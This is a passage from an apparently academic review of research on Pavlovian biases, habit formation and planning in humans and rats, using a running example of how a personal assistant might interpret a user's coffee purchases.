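Guessing would be right half the time, so on average people barely learned to hold still for a reward. But they varied a lot, and in the 2012 experiment 26 of the 47 participants met the researchers' standard for learning all four pictures.

The model that best fitted the 2012 choices adds a Pavlovian term to the learned value of pressing:

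$$W(\text{press}) = Q(\text{press}) + b + \pi\,V(s)$$

Here $Q(\text{press})$ is the cached value of pressing, $b$ is a constant readiness to press, $V(s)$ is the learned value of the picture regardless of the person's choice, and $\pi$ is the strength of the Pavlovian influence. The weight of holding still is just its cached value.

Suppose someone sees the picture that rewards holding still, and a £1 win counts as 4 to her. Holding still wins 80 percent of the time, so it is worth 3.2, and pressing is worth 0.8. If $b$ and $\pi$ are both 0 and she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta$ at 1, she presses by mistake on 8 percent of trials. If $\pi$ is 0.5 instead, the value of the picture settles at about 2.6, which adds 1.3 to pressing, and she presses on 25 percent of trials. As she gets better at holding still, the value of the picture rises and adds more to pressing.

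Levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine levels, weakened the bias. When people who took it had to hold still for a reward, they did so on 65 percent of trials. Dopamine supports Pavlovian behavior in animals, which gave Guitart-Masip and colleagues reason to expect a stronger bias. They suggest that the drug instead changed the balance between controllers.

The bias may also depend on the cue. *Effects of reward and punishment on the interaction between going and stopping* reports a task in which people had to stop one response and make another, but no picture at the start showed them both the right response and what was at stake. People working for rewards and people avoiding punishments performed about equally well. The difference in design could explain this result, so the result limits how far the bias generalizes but doesn't refute the bias.

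### Cues that strengthen other actions

A cue can also strengthen an action it has never been paired with. *The three principles of action* describes the usual demonstration. A rat first hears a sound that predicts food. It then learns, without the sound, to press a lever for food. When the lever is later available, the rat presses it more while the sound is playing, even though the sound doesn't change what pressing produces. This effect is called *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*. It is *specific* if the sound and the lever had led to the same reward, and *general* if they had led to different ones. Similarly, the smell of a bakery could make Ana more likely to order coffee on her phone, even if she had only ever done so at home.

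*Don't Think, Just Feel the Music* (2016) reports on two samples, totaling 243 people, who did a transfer task and a two-step choice task that measures how much they plan. People with stronger transfer planned less, and the researchers suggest that one underlying trait may predispose people to both. This correlation doesn't show that cues stop people from planning. But if it holds outside the laboratory, people whose purchases follow cues closely may also plan less than average in their other choices.

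### "Wanting" and liking

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson explain the pull of cues by separating "liking" from "wanting", which usually occur together. "Liking" is the pleasure a reward gives. "Wanting", which they also call *incentive salience*, makes a cue or a reward grab attention and invite approach. They use quotation marks to distinguish "wanting" from ordinary desire, which rests on what a person thinks an outcome will be like and can be present at the same time. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes "wanting" as a surge that depends on the cue's presence and on the current state of the body and brain, so it can rise when Ana reaches the bakery and fade a street later.

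The main evidence comes from experiments that change dopamine levels. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews studies in which rats with raised dopamine ran more eagerly toward sweet food, ate more of it and worked harder for it. Their pleasure reactions, such as licking their lips, did not reliably change. Addiction is the best-known human case. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, "wanting" for a drug can remain extremely strong long after it stops giving pleasure.

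Not everyone separates effort and pleasure so sharply. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Rolls's theory, in which a single specification of a reward accounts both for working to get it and for the emotion on receiving it. It would be efficient for genes to specify each goal only once. That argument explains well why effort and emotion usually match, but the theory still has to explain why dopamine seems to change the effort and not the pleasure. There is some doubt about that dopamine result, because facial reactions measure pleasure only indirectly.

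### A cue that changed its value overnight

Researchers have often assumed that Pavlovian learning is model-free. A 2013 experiment by M. J. F. Robinson (not Terry Robinson) and Berridge is hard to reconcile with that assumption. Dayan and Berridge give a full account of the experiment.

Researchers trained rats with two levers, each paired with a different sound. One lever and its sound came before a squirt into the mouth of salt water about three times as salty as seawater, and the other pair came before sugar water. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. On a later day, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deprivation, a state the rats had never experienced, and then presented the levers again without any salt or sugar.

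The rats now approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever almost as much as the sugar lever, and more than ten times as much as during training. Their behavior toward the sugar lever and a third lever that had never predicted anything did not change. The reversal occurred the first time they encountered the salt lever in the new state, before they had tasted salt in that state.

A cached value would have kept the rats away, because all their experience with that lever was bad. To respond as they did, they had to predict salt specifically and value it according to their current need. Dayan and Berridge therefore argue that Pavlovian responses can be model-based. Memory alone could not explain the response, since the rats had no memory of salt tasting good. The Pavlovian response adjusted faster than planned actions that change only after the animal tastes the food.

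Other cues continue to motivate behavior after the outcome loses its value. In Holland's (2004) experiments with extended training, rats learned an aversion to a food, but a cue for that food still increased their pressing for it, even though they checked the food dish less when the cue appeared. Dayan and Berridge suggest that with long training the prediction may lose detail, so the cue comes to predict "tasty food" rather than the particular food that now makes the animal sick. This mechanism is not established, and they propose testing it by varying hunger and thirst and offering several kinds of reward. They also suspect that a bodily state changes a cue's motivating effect more readily than a learned aversion does.

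If people work the same way, Ana's gastritis may do little to make the smell of coffee less tempting. Her pain starts after she drinks the coffee, so she usually feels fine when she reaches the bakery. Nausea at the door might deter her more than the doctor's leaflet does.

### Reading a purchase at the bakery

An assistant that sees Ana's card payment at the bakery can infer that something there predicted an outcome she is disposed to approach. The payment may also be evidence of her current state, such as hunger. Suppose the assistant thinks she is as likely to be hungry as not, and that the smell of bread leads her to buy a roll 70 percent of the time when she is hungry and 40 percent when she is not. If she buys one, the probability that she is hungry rises to 64 percent. But, as with an order placed from habit, the assistant can't infer her dinner plans from the purchase if the smell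 would have drawn her in anyway. The purchase also doesn't show that she will enjoy the roll, because the cue could have raised "wanting" without changing liking.

Comparing her behavior with and without the cue would help. If she buys coffee whenever she walks past the bakery but never when she takes another street, the smell is a plausible cause. So is convenience, since she is already at the door. Ordering coffee from home, away from the smell, would be better evidence that she wants it for some other reason, although a phone notification may also act as a cue. Economists have modeled such cue-triggered choices.

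Inaction can mislead an assistant in the same way. Suppose Ana leaves a letter from the tax office unopened for a week, although opening it would let her avoid a fine. An assistant that treated this as a choice might conclude that she cares little about the fine. But she may have left it unopened because the prospect of a loss itself makes it harder to act, as the results with the four pictures suggest. Pressing a key in a laboratory is very different from opening a tax letter, though, so those results may not apply here.

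## How experiments tell planning from habit in people

Ana's order looks the same whether she plans it or places it from habit. Experimenters have the same problem with a rat that presses a lever, and they usually solve it by changing what the action earns and seeing whether the rat keeps pressing. Adams and Dickinson did this in 1981, in what psychologists now call the *outcome devaluation* test. The test gives the field its working definition of a habit, which is an action that continues when its outcome is no longer worth having.

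### Train, devalue, test

A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the rat stop wanting the pellets, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it sick after it eats some. The rat then goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing. If the rat presses less than it would for a food it still wants, the experimenter concludes that it had been pressing to get pellets. If it presses about as much, the experimenter calls the pressing a habit.

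The lever has to deliver nothing because otherwise a rat with only cached values would learn from the unpleasant pellets and start to look like a planner. For the same reason, only Ana's first order after the diagnosis is a fair test, because by her later orders she has also felt the pain.

After long training, rats often, but not always, keep pressing for food they no longer want. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) studied rats whose food depended on the number of presses, so pressing faster earned more. Their pressing stayed goal-directed, and planning seemed to gain influence as training went on. Habits form more readily on *interval schedules*, where food becomes available after some time has passed and extra presses earn almost nothing. Ana gets one coffee for every order, which is closer to the schedule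 in the 2021 study. If people resemble rats in this, her order may be slow to become a habit.

### Overtraining people

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) was the first study to show the effect of long training in people. It put 32 hungry volunteers in a brain scanner. An abstract picture told each volunteer which button to press, and pressing it sometimes earned M&M's or corn chips, on an interval schedule. Half practiced for 16 minutes on one day, and the others practiced six times as long over three days. Everyone then ate one of the two snacks until it stopped being pleasant and went back to the buttons for three minutes without rewards.

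People with one day of practice pressed less for the snack they had just eaten too much of, while people with three days pressed about as much for it as for the other snack. With practice, the pictures also produced more activity in the posterior putamen, which may correspond to the region that rats need for habits. The behavioral result comes from only 31 people, after the researchers excluded one outlier, but it held when they included that person.

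Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and her collaborators tried five times to produce habits by overtraining. They reported the results in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018):

| Task | People | Least and most practice | Did more practice make people less sensitive to devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 and 33 trials per cue | No |
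| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 and 96 trials per cue | Not consistently |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per cue | No |
| Press for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 and 8,600 presses | No |
| Press for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 and 11,400 presses | No |

In the shock task, the experimenters devalued one outcome by disconnecting the electrode on one wrist. People's response rate fell by 74 percentage points for that wrist's warning and by only 2 points for the other. In the coin task, a pretend stock market crash made some coins costly to earn. People had one second to respond to each picture, and they still responded mainly for the coins that had kept their value.

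The two snack experiments followed the 2009 procedure closely but outside a scanner. In both, the results were nearly four times as likely if practice had no effect on sensitivity to devaluation as if it had one. In Amsterdam, people with three days of practice cut their pressing for the unwanted snack by 1.65 presses a second and for the other snack by only 0.26. They were also more likely than the one-day group to say they had pressed without having to remember to. Practice may therefore have made pressing feel more automatic without making it less sensitive to what people wanted.

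De Wit and colleagues point out that they told people every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more snacks, whereas Tricomi and colleagues said so only on the first day. In Tricomi and colleagues' 2009 study, people with one day of practice had therefore heard this shortly before the test, while people with three days of practice had heard it two days earlier. Some of the apparent effect of practice may have come from forgetting the instructions.

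*Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression of habitual control in humans* (Pool, Gera and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger replication of the snack task, with 306 people in four laboratories and a main analysis registered in advance. It found no reliable effect of training duration in any of its five samples. When the results were combined with those of the earlier snack experiments, devaluation shifted pressing by 0.54 standard deviations after one day of practice and by 0.41 after three days. The shift was smaller after more practice, as the overtraining account predicts, but chance could easily produce a difference of this size.

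Changing the test hasn't helped much either. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* reports that five times as much training in avoiding something unpleasant did not make people more habitual, though all the training was in one session. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes a test meant to weaken the link between an action and its reward instead of lowering the reward's value. Three days of practice made no detectable difference to the results.

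### When people still want the snack

Pool and colleagues also looked at individuals, most of whom seemed to act out of habit. After devaluation, 212 of the 306 people changed their pressing little or not at all, including 68 percent of those with one day of practice and 71 percent of those with three. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task might create habits so quickly that most people already had them after one day. In an exploratory analysis of a subset of 199 people, those with little anxiety and worry became less sensitive to devaluation with practice, while those with more already looked habitual after one day.

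An assistant should suspect habit almost everywhere if 16 minutes of pressing can create one, but *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, July 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it can. The paper argues that many of these people were still planning. They had eaten a lot of M&M's, but they didn't have to eat the ones they earned next, so they might have wanted some for later. They might also have thought that a high score was the point of the experiment, or pressed because they were bored. On average, people said they liked the snack less after eating it, but some may still have liked it as much as before.

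The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with money. After training, one of the two outcomes became a loss, and the other remained a gain. Of the 107 students in the main analysis, 55 had practiced for one day and 52 for three. The extra practice again had no effect, but this time most people responded as planners would. People looked more habitual if the devaluation had been less effective for them or if they had misunderstood it. When the researchers reanalyzed the data from Pool and colleagues, they also found that habit-like pressing went with weak devaluation. They did not find the relationship with stress.

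Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalyzed data from *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain at the individual and group levels*, which repeated the 2009 experiment with 123 people in a scanner. The scanner had seemed a possible explanation for the original result because lying in one may be stressful. But they found no effect of practice in the repeat either.

An experiment on cues gives independent evidence that the strength of devaluation matters. In *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, Eder and Dignath (2019) describe how people learned to work for two lemonades and to match each with a symbol. At first, seeing a lemonade's symbol made people work harder for that lemonade, as in the transfer experiments with rats. The researchers then made one lemonade taste bad with an additive. When people had to drink their earnings right after each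 block of trials, the symbol for the spoiled lemonade no longer made them work harder for it. When they could take their earnings away in bottles, the symbol's effect disappeared in the first block but returned in the second.

Incomplete devaluation can badly inflate estimates of how many people act from habit. Suppose 20 percent of people press from habit and always continue, while the other 80 percent are planners who stop if they no longer want the snack. If 30 percent of the planners still want it, 44 percent of all participants continue. An experimenter who counted all of them as habitual would report more than twice the true number.

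This explanation seems more likely than habits that form in 16 minutes, because a purely habitual action shouldn't depend on how much a person still wants its outcome. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the link between weak devaluation and continued pressing is a correlation and the researchers did not preregister some of the key analyses. Planning also handles clear changes best, such as a message that a button now loses money, so the new procedure could hide weak habits that would show up elsewhere.

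### Tasks that reveal the effect of practice

Planning may be so quick and easy in these tasks that it overrides any habits people have. Experimenters can test this by giving people too little time to plan. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Hardwick and colleagues used a *forced-response task*, which controls how long people have to prepare a response. People responded habitually when they had to answer quickly, and the same people responded according to their current goal when they had longer.

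*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, a 2025 study, shows that the effect of extra practice can appear mainly in fast responses. People learned two sets of responses and had to switch between them. When they responded within about half a second to a second, those who had practiced one set a great deal were more biased toward it than those with moderate practice. The difference had largely gone at about two and a half to three seconds, so weaker planning in the people who had practiced more is unlikely to explain it.

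These experiments are good evidence that practice makes a response come to mind quickly, but they do not show that an outdated estimate of reward produces the response. A person could instead have learned to associate the cue with the response, as value-free theories of habit propose. The difference matters for an assistant because what it can infer about reward from a habit depends on which explanation is right.

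Another approach uses habits that people already have. Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, asked 50 students to press a key when they saw a traffic light of one color and to hold still for another. Half saw red and green lights, and the others saw blue and purple. People were more accurate when green meant press and red meant stop than when the rule was reversed. Reversing the rule for blue and purple made no such difference. In later experiments, feedback on performance did not remove the red-green difference, but feedback combined with a cash incentive did.

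Years of experience with traffic lights clearly affect how people respond. But the reversed rule may be hard because it conflicts with the meaning of the colors. Also, no outcome lost its value as coffee did for Ana. The incentive's effect suggests that people could override the old response when they had a reason to try.

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, came closer to everyday life by running the task on people's phones. Players could open an app whenever they liked to look for gold, which the researchers exchanged for real money. Each visit took about ten seconds and cost a little gold, and about one in three yielded gold. On the third day for one group and the tenth day for two others, players saw a message that their warehouse was full and could take no more gold until the next day. Further visits that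 day therefore cost gold and earned nothing.

In the researchers' statistical model, people with three days of practice cut their visits by about 88 percent compared with the day before, while the two groups with ten days of practice cut theirs by about 77 and 72 percent. The laboratory experiments had failed to find this effect of longer practice. Checking the app often is also more like a daily routine than pressing a button for snacks in a laboratory.

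Even so, the result is fragile. The model the researchers registered in advance fitted the data badly, and they chose another after comparing several alternatives. They also gave each person a score, where 0 means that the full warehouse made no difference and 1 that the person stopped completely. The average score was nearly the same after three days of practice (0.47) as after ten (0.45), and the share of people who stopped completely was no smaller after longer practice. Visits fell steeply in every group, so most people evidently responded to the message even after ten days.

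### The two-step task

An experimenter can use outcome devaluation only once per person, because people who have learned that a reward can lose its value may watch for it to happen again. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw, Samuel Gershman and others published a task that tests for planning on every trial. It is now among the most common ways to measure how much a person plans, and it is the older task that Kool and colleagues compared with their spaceship game.

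Suppose Ana can take a red or a blue tram. The red tram usually goes to the harbor, but on 30 percent of mornings it goes to the market instead. The blue tram does the reverse. Each place has a café, and the chance of a good coffee at each changes slowly, so she has to keep learning. This morning she took the red tram, ended up at the market and had a good coffee.

If she relies on cached values, she credits the red tram with the good coffee and takes it again. If she plans, she notices that the market is now the better place and that the blue tram is the better way to get there. Suppose she had valued both cafés and both trams at 0.5, with a good coffee worth 1 and a learning rate of 0.2. The good coffee raises the value of the market to 0.6. If she plans, she now values the red tram at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and the blue tram at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57. If she instead updates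 the red tram's cached value directly from the coffee, it rises to 0.6, and the blue tram's stays at 0.5.

| This morning on the red tram | Tomorrow, with cached values | Tomorrow, with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Usual stop, good coffee | Red | Red |
| Usual stop, bad coffee | Blue | Blue |
| Rare stop, good coffee | Red | Blue |
| Rare stop, bad coffee | Blue | Red |

Only rare transitions distinguish planning from the use of cached values. In the original experiment, people's choices showed signs of both. People tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, as cached values predict, but that tendency depended on whether the transition was common or rare, as planning predicts. Researchers usually summarize the mixture with a weight, like the one Held and colleagues fitted to their students' choices.

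Existing comparisons give little support for treating the model-free part of this mixture as a measure of habit. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that gave people both the two-step task and an outcome devaluation test. In both, people who planned more in the two-step task adjusted better to devaluation, but the strength of their model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. A comparison with the coin task had the same result. The two-step task may therefore measure planning reasonably well but habit hardly at all.

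In 2020 Feher da Silva and Hare questioned even the evidence for model-free learning. When they gave people fuller instructions, choices became mainly model-based, with little sign of model-free learning. They also showed that a person who only plans, but with a mistaken model of the task, can look like they are mixing planning with model-free learning. Suppose Ana believes the red tram brings her luck at whichever café she visits. After a good coffee at the market, she takes the red tram again. Someone relying on cached values would do the same, but Ana has looked ahead and chosen what she expects to be best.

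Feher da Silva and Hare found signs that many people misunderstand the task. This weakens the two-step task as evidence for a separate model-free controller, although better instructions may also simply encourage people to plan. Outside the laboratory, people rarely get instructions, and false beliefs about what causes what are common. So an assistant will probably see a lot of behavior that looks model-free but comes from planning with false beliefs. If Ana's behavior comes from such a belief, telling her that the trams don't affect the coffee would change it at once, whereas a cached value would adjust only with experience.

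### Automatic evaluations can use a model

The word "habit" suggests a response that is fast and effortless, but also out of date. Many researchers have assumed that these properties go together, so that automatic responses are model-free and deliberate ones are model-based. Melnikoff and Kurdi tested this assumption in three experiments with 2,572 people in all (*Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, 2025).

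An earlier finding had seemed to support the assumption. People learned that choosing one of two invented social groups led to a certain shape and then points, while choosing the other led to a different shape and a loss. They then saw the shapes swap consequences, without seeing the groups. Most could work out which group would now earn them points. But in a test that measures automatic preferences by how quickly people sort names and words, they still favored the group that had earned them points before.

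Melnikoff and Kurdi got the same result, but they also asked people what they thought of the groups. The swap changed neither people's considered preferences nor their judgment that the group that used to pay was morally better. A planner might well keep preferring a group she thinks is good, so the quick preference was not evidence against planning.

The researchers then replaced the groups with pinecones and seeds, which ran a machine that gave a piglet food or water. Either food or water made the piglet grow, and the other made it shrink. Players first tried to grow the biggest pig. Some later learned that food and water had swapped effects, and others that the smallest pig would now win. The score for automatic preference on the sorting test was 0.38 with no change, 0.21 after the swap and 0.22 after the change of goal. The last experiment measured automatic preferences in a different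 way, and both changes reduced the preference from 0.21 to 0.03.

People had not tried the pinecones and seeds again after the change, so simple cached values would have stayed the same. The successor representation doesn't explain the result well either, because it would let people adjust to the new goal but not to the swap. Automatic preferences can evidently draw on a model of what leads to what.

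It is less clear whether people look ahead automatically. After learning about the change, participants watched ten examples of its effects. They could have worked out their new preferences then and recalled them during the test. They also had only 20 learning trials, so the experiments do not show what happens to a preference after years of repetition. Still, if Ana now winces at the sight of a latte, her quick reaction may reflect what she knows about her stomach.

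Eder and Dignath question the division between habitual and planned action. They argue that actions are more or less habitual depending on how closely they follow the situation and how closely they follow the outcomes a person wants. An action can also be habitual at one level and planned at another. They describe a man who drinks beer after work out of routine, without caring much about the taste, but does so because he wants to enjoy his evening. Ana may likewise drink her coffee without thinking about it, as part of a morning routine that she would choose again if asked.

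Collins and Cockburn argued in a 2020 review that simple dichotomies had narrowed research on learning. They cautioned against matching computational methods too confidently to mental processes, and proposed studying the many components of learning and decision making in more detail. This seems right for explaining behavior, but a designer may still find a two-controller model a useful approximation if she doesn't take a good fit as proof that the mind contains two controllers.

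### What a designer can build on

The most reliable finding is that people can adjust a well-practiced action when its outcome changes, if they know about the change, care about it and have time to respond. So if Ana keeps ordering coffee for weeks after the diagnosis, an assistant should consider that she doesn't believe the diagnosis or thinks the coffee is worth the pain before concluding that she is acting from habit. But laboratory training lasts for days, and de Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days on average to form, so the experiments provide little evidence about an order she has placed for years.

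A designer can also expect practice to matter most when people respond quickly, though the exact times from the laboratory won't carry over. In the 2025 study, three seconds was enough for people to overcome their practiced response, and ordering on a phone takes longer than that. But those people were trying to respond correctly, while Ana may spend the time thinking about a meeting. She may also tap "order again" quickly because she planned her order before picking up the phone, so speed is at best weak evidence of whether she is acting from habit or planning.

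No experiment supports a rule for calculating how likely an action is to be habitual from the number of times a person has repeated it. The ten-day phone experiment showed only an average effect of practice, and de Wit and colleagues found no effect after thousands of presses. An assistant also shouldn't use a person's score on the two-step task to measure their habits. Treating a habit as a cached value is a modeling choice, because none of the experiments that found an effect of practice showed that people had stored an old reward.

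This uncertainty affects how much the assistant can learn from Ana's coffee order on the eleventh morning. If it again starts out thinking coffee and tea are equally likely to be better for her, and assumes a 20 percent chance that she ordered from habit, her order raises the probability that coffee is better for her to 0.75. If it assumes an 80 percent chance, the probability rises only to 0.54. A designer cannot learn from the experiments which assumption is closer to the truth for a person like Ana.

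## What a habit stores and how far it lags behind present values

Even if the assistant learned that Ana had ordered her coffee purely out of habit, it would still have to work out what the habit implies about reward. That depends on what the habit stores from earlier mornings. It may store an estimate of how good coffee is, or only a tendency to repeat what she usually does at eight o'clock, with no record of whether she enjoyed it.

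### Habits as averages of past reward

In the cached-value theory, Ana's habit comes from her stored values, 10 for coffee and 6 for tea. After many cups, a stored value is roughly an average of past rewards, weighted toward recent ones. With the learning rate $\alpha$ at 0.1, the latest cup counts for 10 percent of the average, the one before it for 9 percent, and the last seven cups together for just over half.

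An assistant that could read this average would learn that coffee has been good lately and how much better it has been than tea. But the average covers only what Ana has tried. If she has never ordered the café's hot chocolate, its cached value hasn't changed from its starting point, and her coffee habit is no evidence that she likes coffee more than chocolate. A harm she feels much later, such as a bad night's sleep, may never affect the cached value of ordering coffee.

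### Habits as records of repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, gave mathematical form to an older idea in psychology, that a familiar situation triggers an action directly, without the person evaluating what the action will bring. In their model, each action $a$ in a situation $s$ has a *habit strength* $H$, which changes after every choice:

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha_H\,(x_a - H(s,a))$$

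Here $x_a$ is 1 if the person took action $a$ and 0 if she took another. The rule is the cached-value update with $x_a$ in place of the reward. *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* applies it to a choice between two options, where each choice strengthens the habit for the chosen option and weakens the habit for the other.

If Ana starts with no habit and $\alpha_H$ is 0.1, ten coffees in a row raise the habit strength of coffee to 0.65, and 30 raise it to 0.96. If she orders coffee on some mornings and tea on others, each drink's habit strength settles near the share of mornings she orders it.

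A value-free habit can still form because of value. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues explain in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that the habit system learns from every action, including planned ones. If Ana plans each order for three months and chooses coffee every time, she also builds a coffee habit. The habit then continues a choice she first made for good reasons, but it doesn't store those reasons.

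The habit also exaggerates the preference behind it. Suppose Ana prefers coffee to tea by 1 point and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with $\beta$ at 1. Without any habit, she orders coffee on 73 percent of mornings. If habit adds twice the difference in habit strength to that 1 point, each coffee makes the next one more likely, and she ends up ordering it on 94 percent of mornings.

The model in *Habits without Values* reproduces the finding that habits persist after the experimenter makes the outcome worthless, and after the action stops affecting whether the outcome arrives. It also reproduces *perseveration*, the common tendency to repeat a choice regardless of how it turned out. Cached values explain perseveration poorly, since a bad result should lower the action's cached value and make a repeat less likely.

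The model explains why rats form habits more readily when pressing faster brings almost no extra food. It gives more control to whichever system distinguishes more sharply between the available actions. In this case, the planning system values pressing and resting almost equally, while the habit system values one much more than the other, so control passes to habit sooner.

The brain evidence is harder to interpret. Planning and habit depend on separable brain regions, but signals of model-based and model-free learning tend to appear in largely overlapping regions, mostly ones associated with planning. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues suggest that both kinds of learning belong to a single goal-directed system that uses values, and that habit is separate and does not use them. Ana could then have a plan, a cached value and a habit, all influencing the same order.

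The model needs some process to divide control between the systems, but evidence for a separate arbitrator in the brain is limited, as Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*. They keep the value-free habit but drop the arbitrator. In their version, the options race toward a threshold. Habit gives an option a head start, and the person's current goals determine how fast that option moves.

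Suppose the threshold is 1. Coffee starts at 0.9 because Ana usually orders it, but gains only 0.05 per step because she knows it is bad for her stomach. Tea starts at 0.1 and gains 0.2 per step. Coffee reaches the threshold in two steps and tea would need five, so she orders coffee even though her current goals favor tea.

Zhang and colleagues used this model to simulate animals that pressed a lever for food that then lost its value. After 40 training trials, the simulated animals soon pressed less, but after 240 they pressed almost as much as animals whose food had kept its value. The model also predicts that decisions slow down abruptly after an outcome loses its value, even when the habit is strong. If that holds for people, an unusual hesitation before Ana's usual order could be a sign that something has changed. But Zhang and colleagues tested the model against known patterns, not individual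 people's choices, and larger experiments in people have mostly failed to find the overtraining effect that the model reproduces here.

### Learning that ignores mistakes

Anne Collins, a psychologist at Berkeley, argues that much of what looks like reward learning in people combines working memory, which holds a few things in mind briefly, with a value-free habit. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, Collins (2025) analyzed seven data sets from 594 people. In each block, participants saw two to six pictures, one at a time, and learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each. Each picture usually appeared 10 to 15 times.

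Someone learning which key goes with each of two pictures can remember the answers. With six pictures, working memory runs short, and people rely more on a slower learning process. Collins examined people's mistakes to find out what that process learns. Each picture has one correct key and two wrong ones. Suppose someone has pressed the left key twice for a triangle and was told both times that it was wrong, but has never tried the right-hand key, which is also wrong. If the slow process learns from reward, the left key has lost value, and her next mistake should usually be the right-hand key. If it tracks only how often she has pressed each key, her next mistake is more likely to be the left key again.

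People avoided their earlier mistakes in blocks with few pictures, but in four of the five datasets that included six-picture blocks, they no longer did so in those blocks. In two of the datasets, people's late mistakes in the larger blocks tended to be ones they had already made more often. The model that fitted all six datasets best combined working memory with a slow process that responded to "incorrect" exactly as it responded to "correct".

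In the seventh dataset, the feedback was sometimes misleading, so averaging over several trials, as cached values do, helped. The same kind of model fitted best, though only 34 people took part.

In Collins's simulations, a habit process that ignores mistakes performed at chance by itself. When working memory had half the influence on each choice, good choices became more frequent, and the habit process strengthened them. It came to favor the better option, and its preferences looked much like those of a reward learner. Researchers who fitted reward-learning models to such data could easily have mistaken a habit for a cached value.

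The error pattern is strong evidence against the usual reward-learning models of this task, because extra randomness does not explain it. It is weaker evidence about habits like Ana's, because the habits in these experiments were minutes old and being told an answer is wrong is much milder than stomach pain. Collins also tried a model with all three processes, which fitted worse but could reproduce the error pattern. She therefore does not rule out that people also learn cached values, which might show up in other tasks.

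Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, used neural networks to find out what a good model of people's choices has to contain. They also found that a single running estimate of reward is not enough, but their model needed several flexible memories of the past, which are not the same as a habit. Kevin Miller, a coauthor of *Habits without Values*, also worked on this study, so the two projects are not entirely independent.

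Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response separately from how much it earned. They agreed their plan with the journal before collecting data. More frequent choices during training produced stronger habits at test, as the value-free theory predicts. But this kind of habit had little relation to habit as measured by value-based tasks, which suggests that psychologists have been using "habit" to mean more than one thing.

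Dopamine may provide the *action prediction error* in the habit rule, $x_a - H(s,a)$, which is the difference between what the animal did and what it usually does. Technology Networks' *Why do we keep doing things that don't feel rewarding?* describes a 2025 study in which Greenstreet and colleagues found a dopamine signal of this kind in mice. The researchers were still testing whether disrupting the signal stops habits from forming.

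These results make it likely that repetition alone can strengthen an action in people. Cached values may still play a part in long-standing habits, so an assistant has to allow for both.

### Seven bad coffees or seven deliberate teas

The two theories imply different lags between a change in what is good for Ana and a change in what she orders by habit. To calculate both lags, we use a learning rate of 0.1 and start on the morning after the diagnosis. Coffee is now worth 2 to her and tea 6, but the cached value of coffee is still 10. In the value-free theory, coffee has a habit strength of 1 and tea has a habit strength of 0.

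If Ana acts on cached values, she keeps ordering coffee, and after $n$ painful cups the cached value is

$$Q_n = 2 + 8\,(0.9^n)$$

It falls below 6 after the seventh cup. If she instead has a value-free habit, painful cups don't weaken it, because each one is another repetition. The habit weakens only when she orders something else. After she deliberately orders tea $n$ times in a row, the habit strength of coffee is $0.9^n$ and that of tea is $1 - 0.9^n$, so tea overtakes coffee after the seventh order.

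| Orders since the diagnosis | Cached value of coffee, if she drinks coffee (tea is 6) | Habit strength of coffee, if she drinks coffee | Habit strength of coffee, if she orders tea | Habit strength of tea, if she orders tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 14 | 3.8 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

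Both counts are seven only because tea's value of 6 is halfway between coffee's old value of 10 and its new value of 2. If tea were worth 4, Ana would need 14 painful cups of coffee before its cached value fell below tea's, and if tea were worth 9, she would need two. If coffee made her so ill that it was worth −40, one cup would be enough. The value-free habit would still take seven teas to change in every case, because it doesn't depend on how painful the coffee is or how good the tea is.

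According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition, not reward* (2019), Amitai Shenhav and his coauthors on *Habits without Values* concluded that learning the new value of an outcome should be enough to change a habit that stores value, while a habit that stores repetition changes only when the person acts differently.

If Ana plans only on Mondays and orders tea then, her tea habit never rises above 0.25, and her coffee habit stays much stronger. Wood and Neal (2007) similarly argue in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* that habits change little when goals change or when people occasionally act against their habits. If habits stored cached values instead, the four coffees a week would end her coffee habit within two weeks, whatever she did on Mondays.

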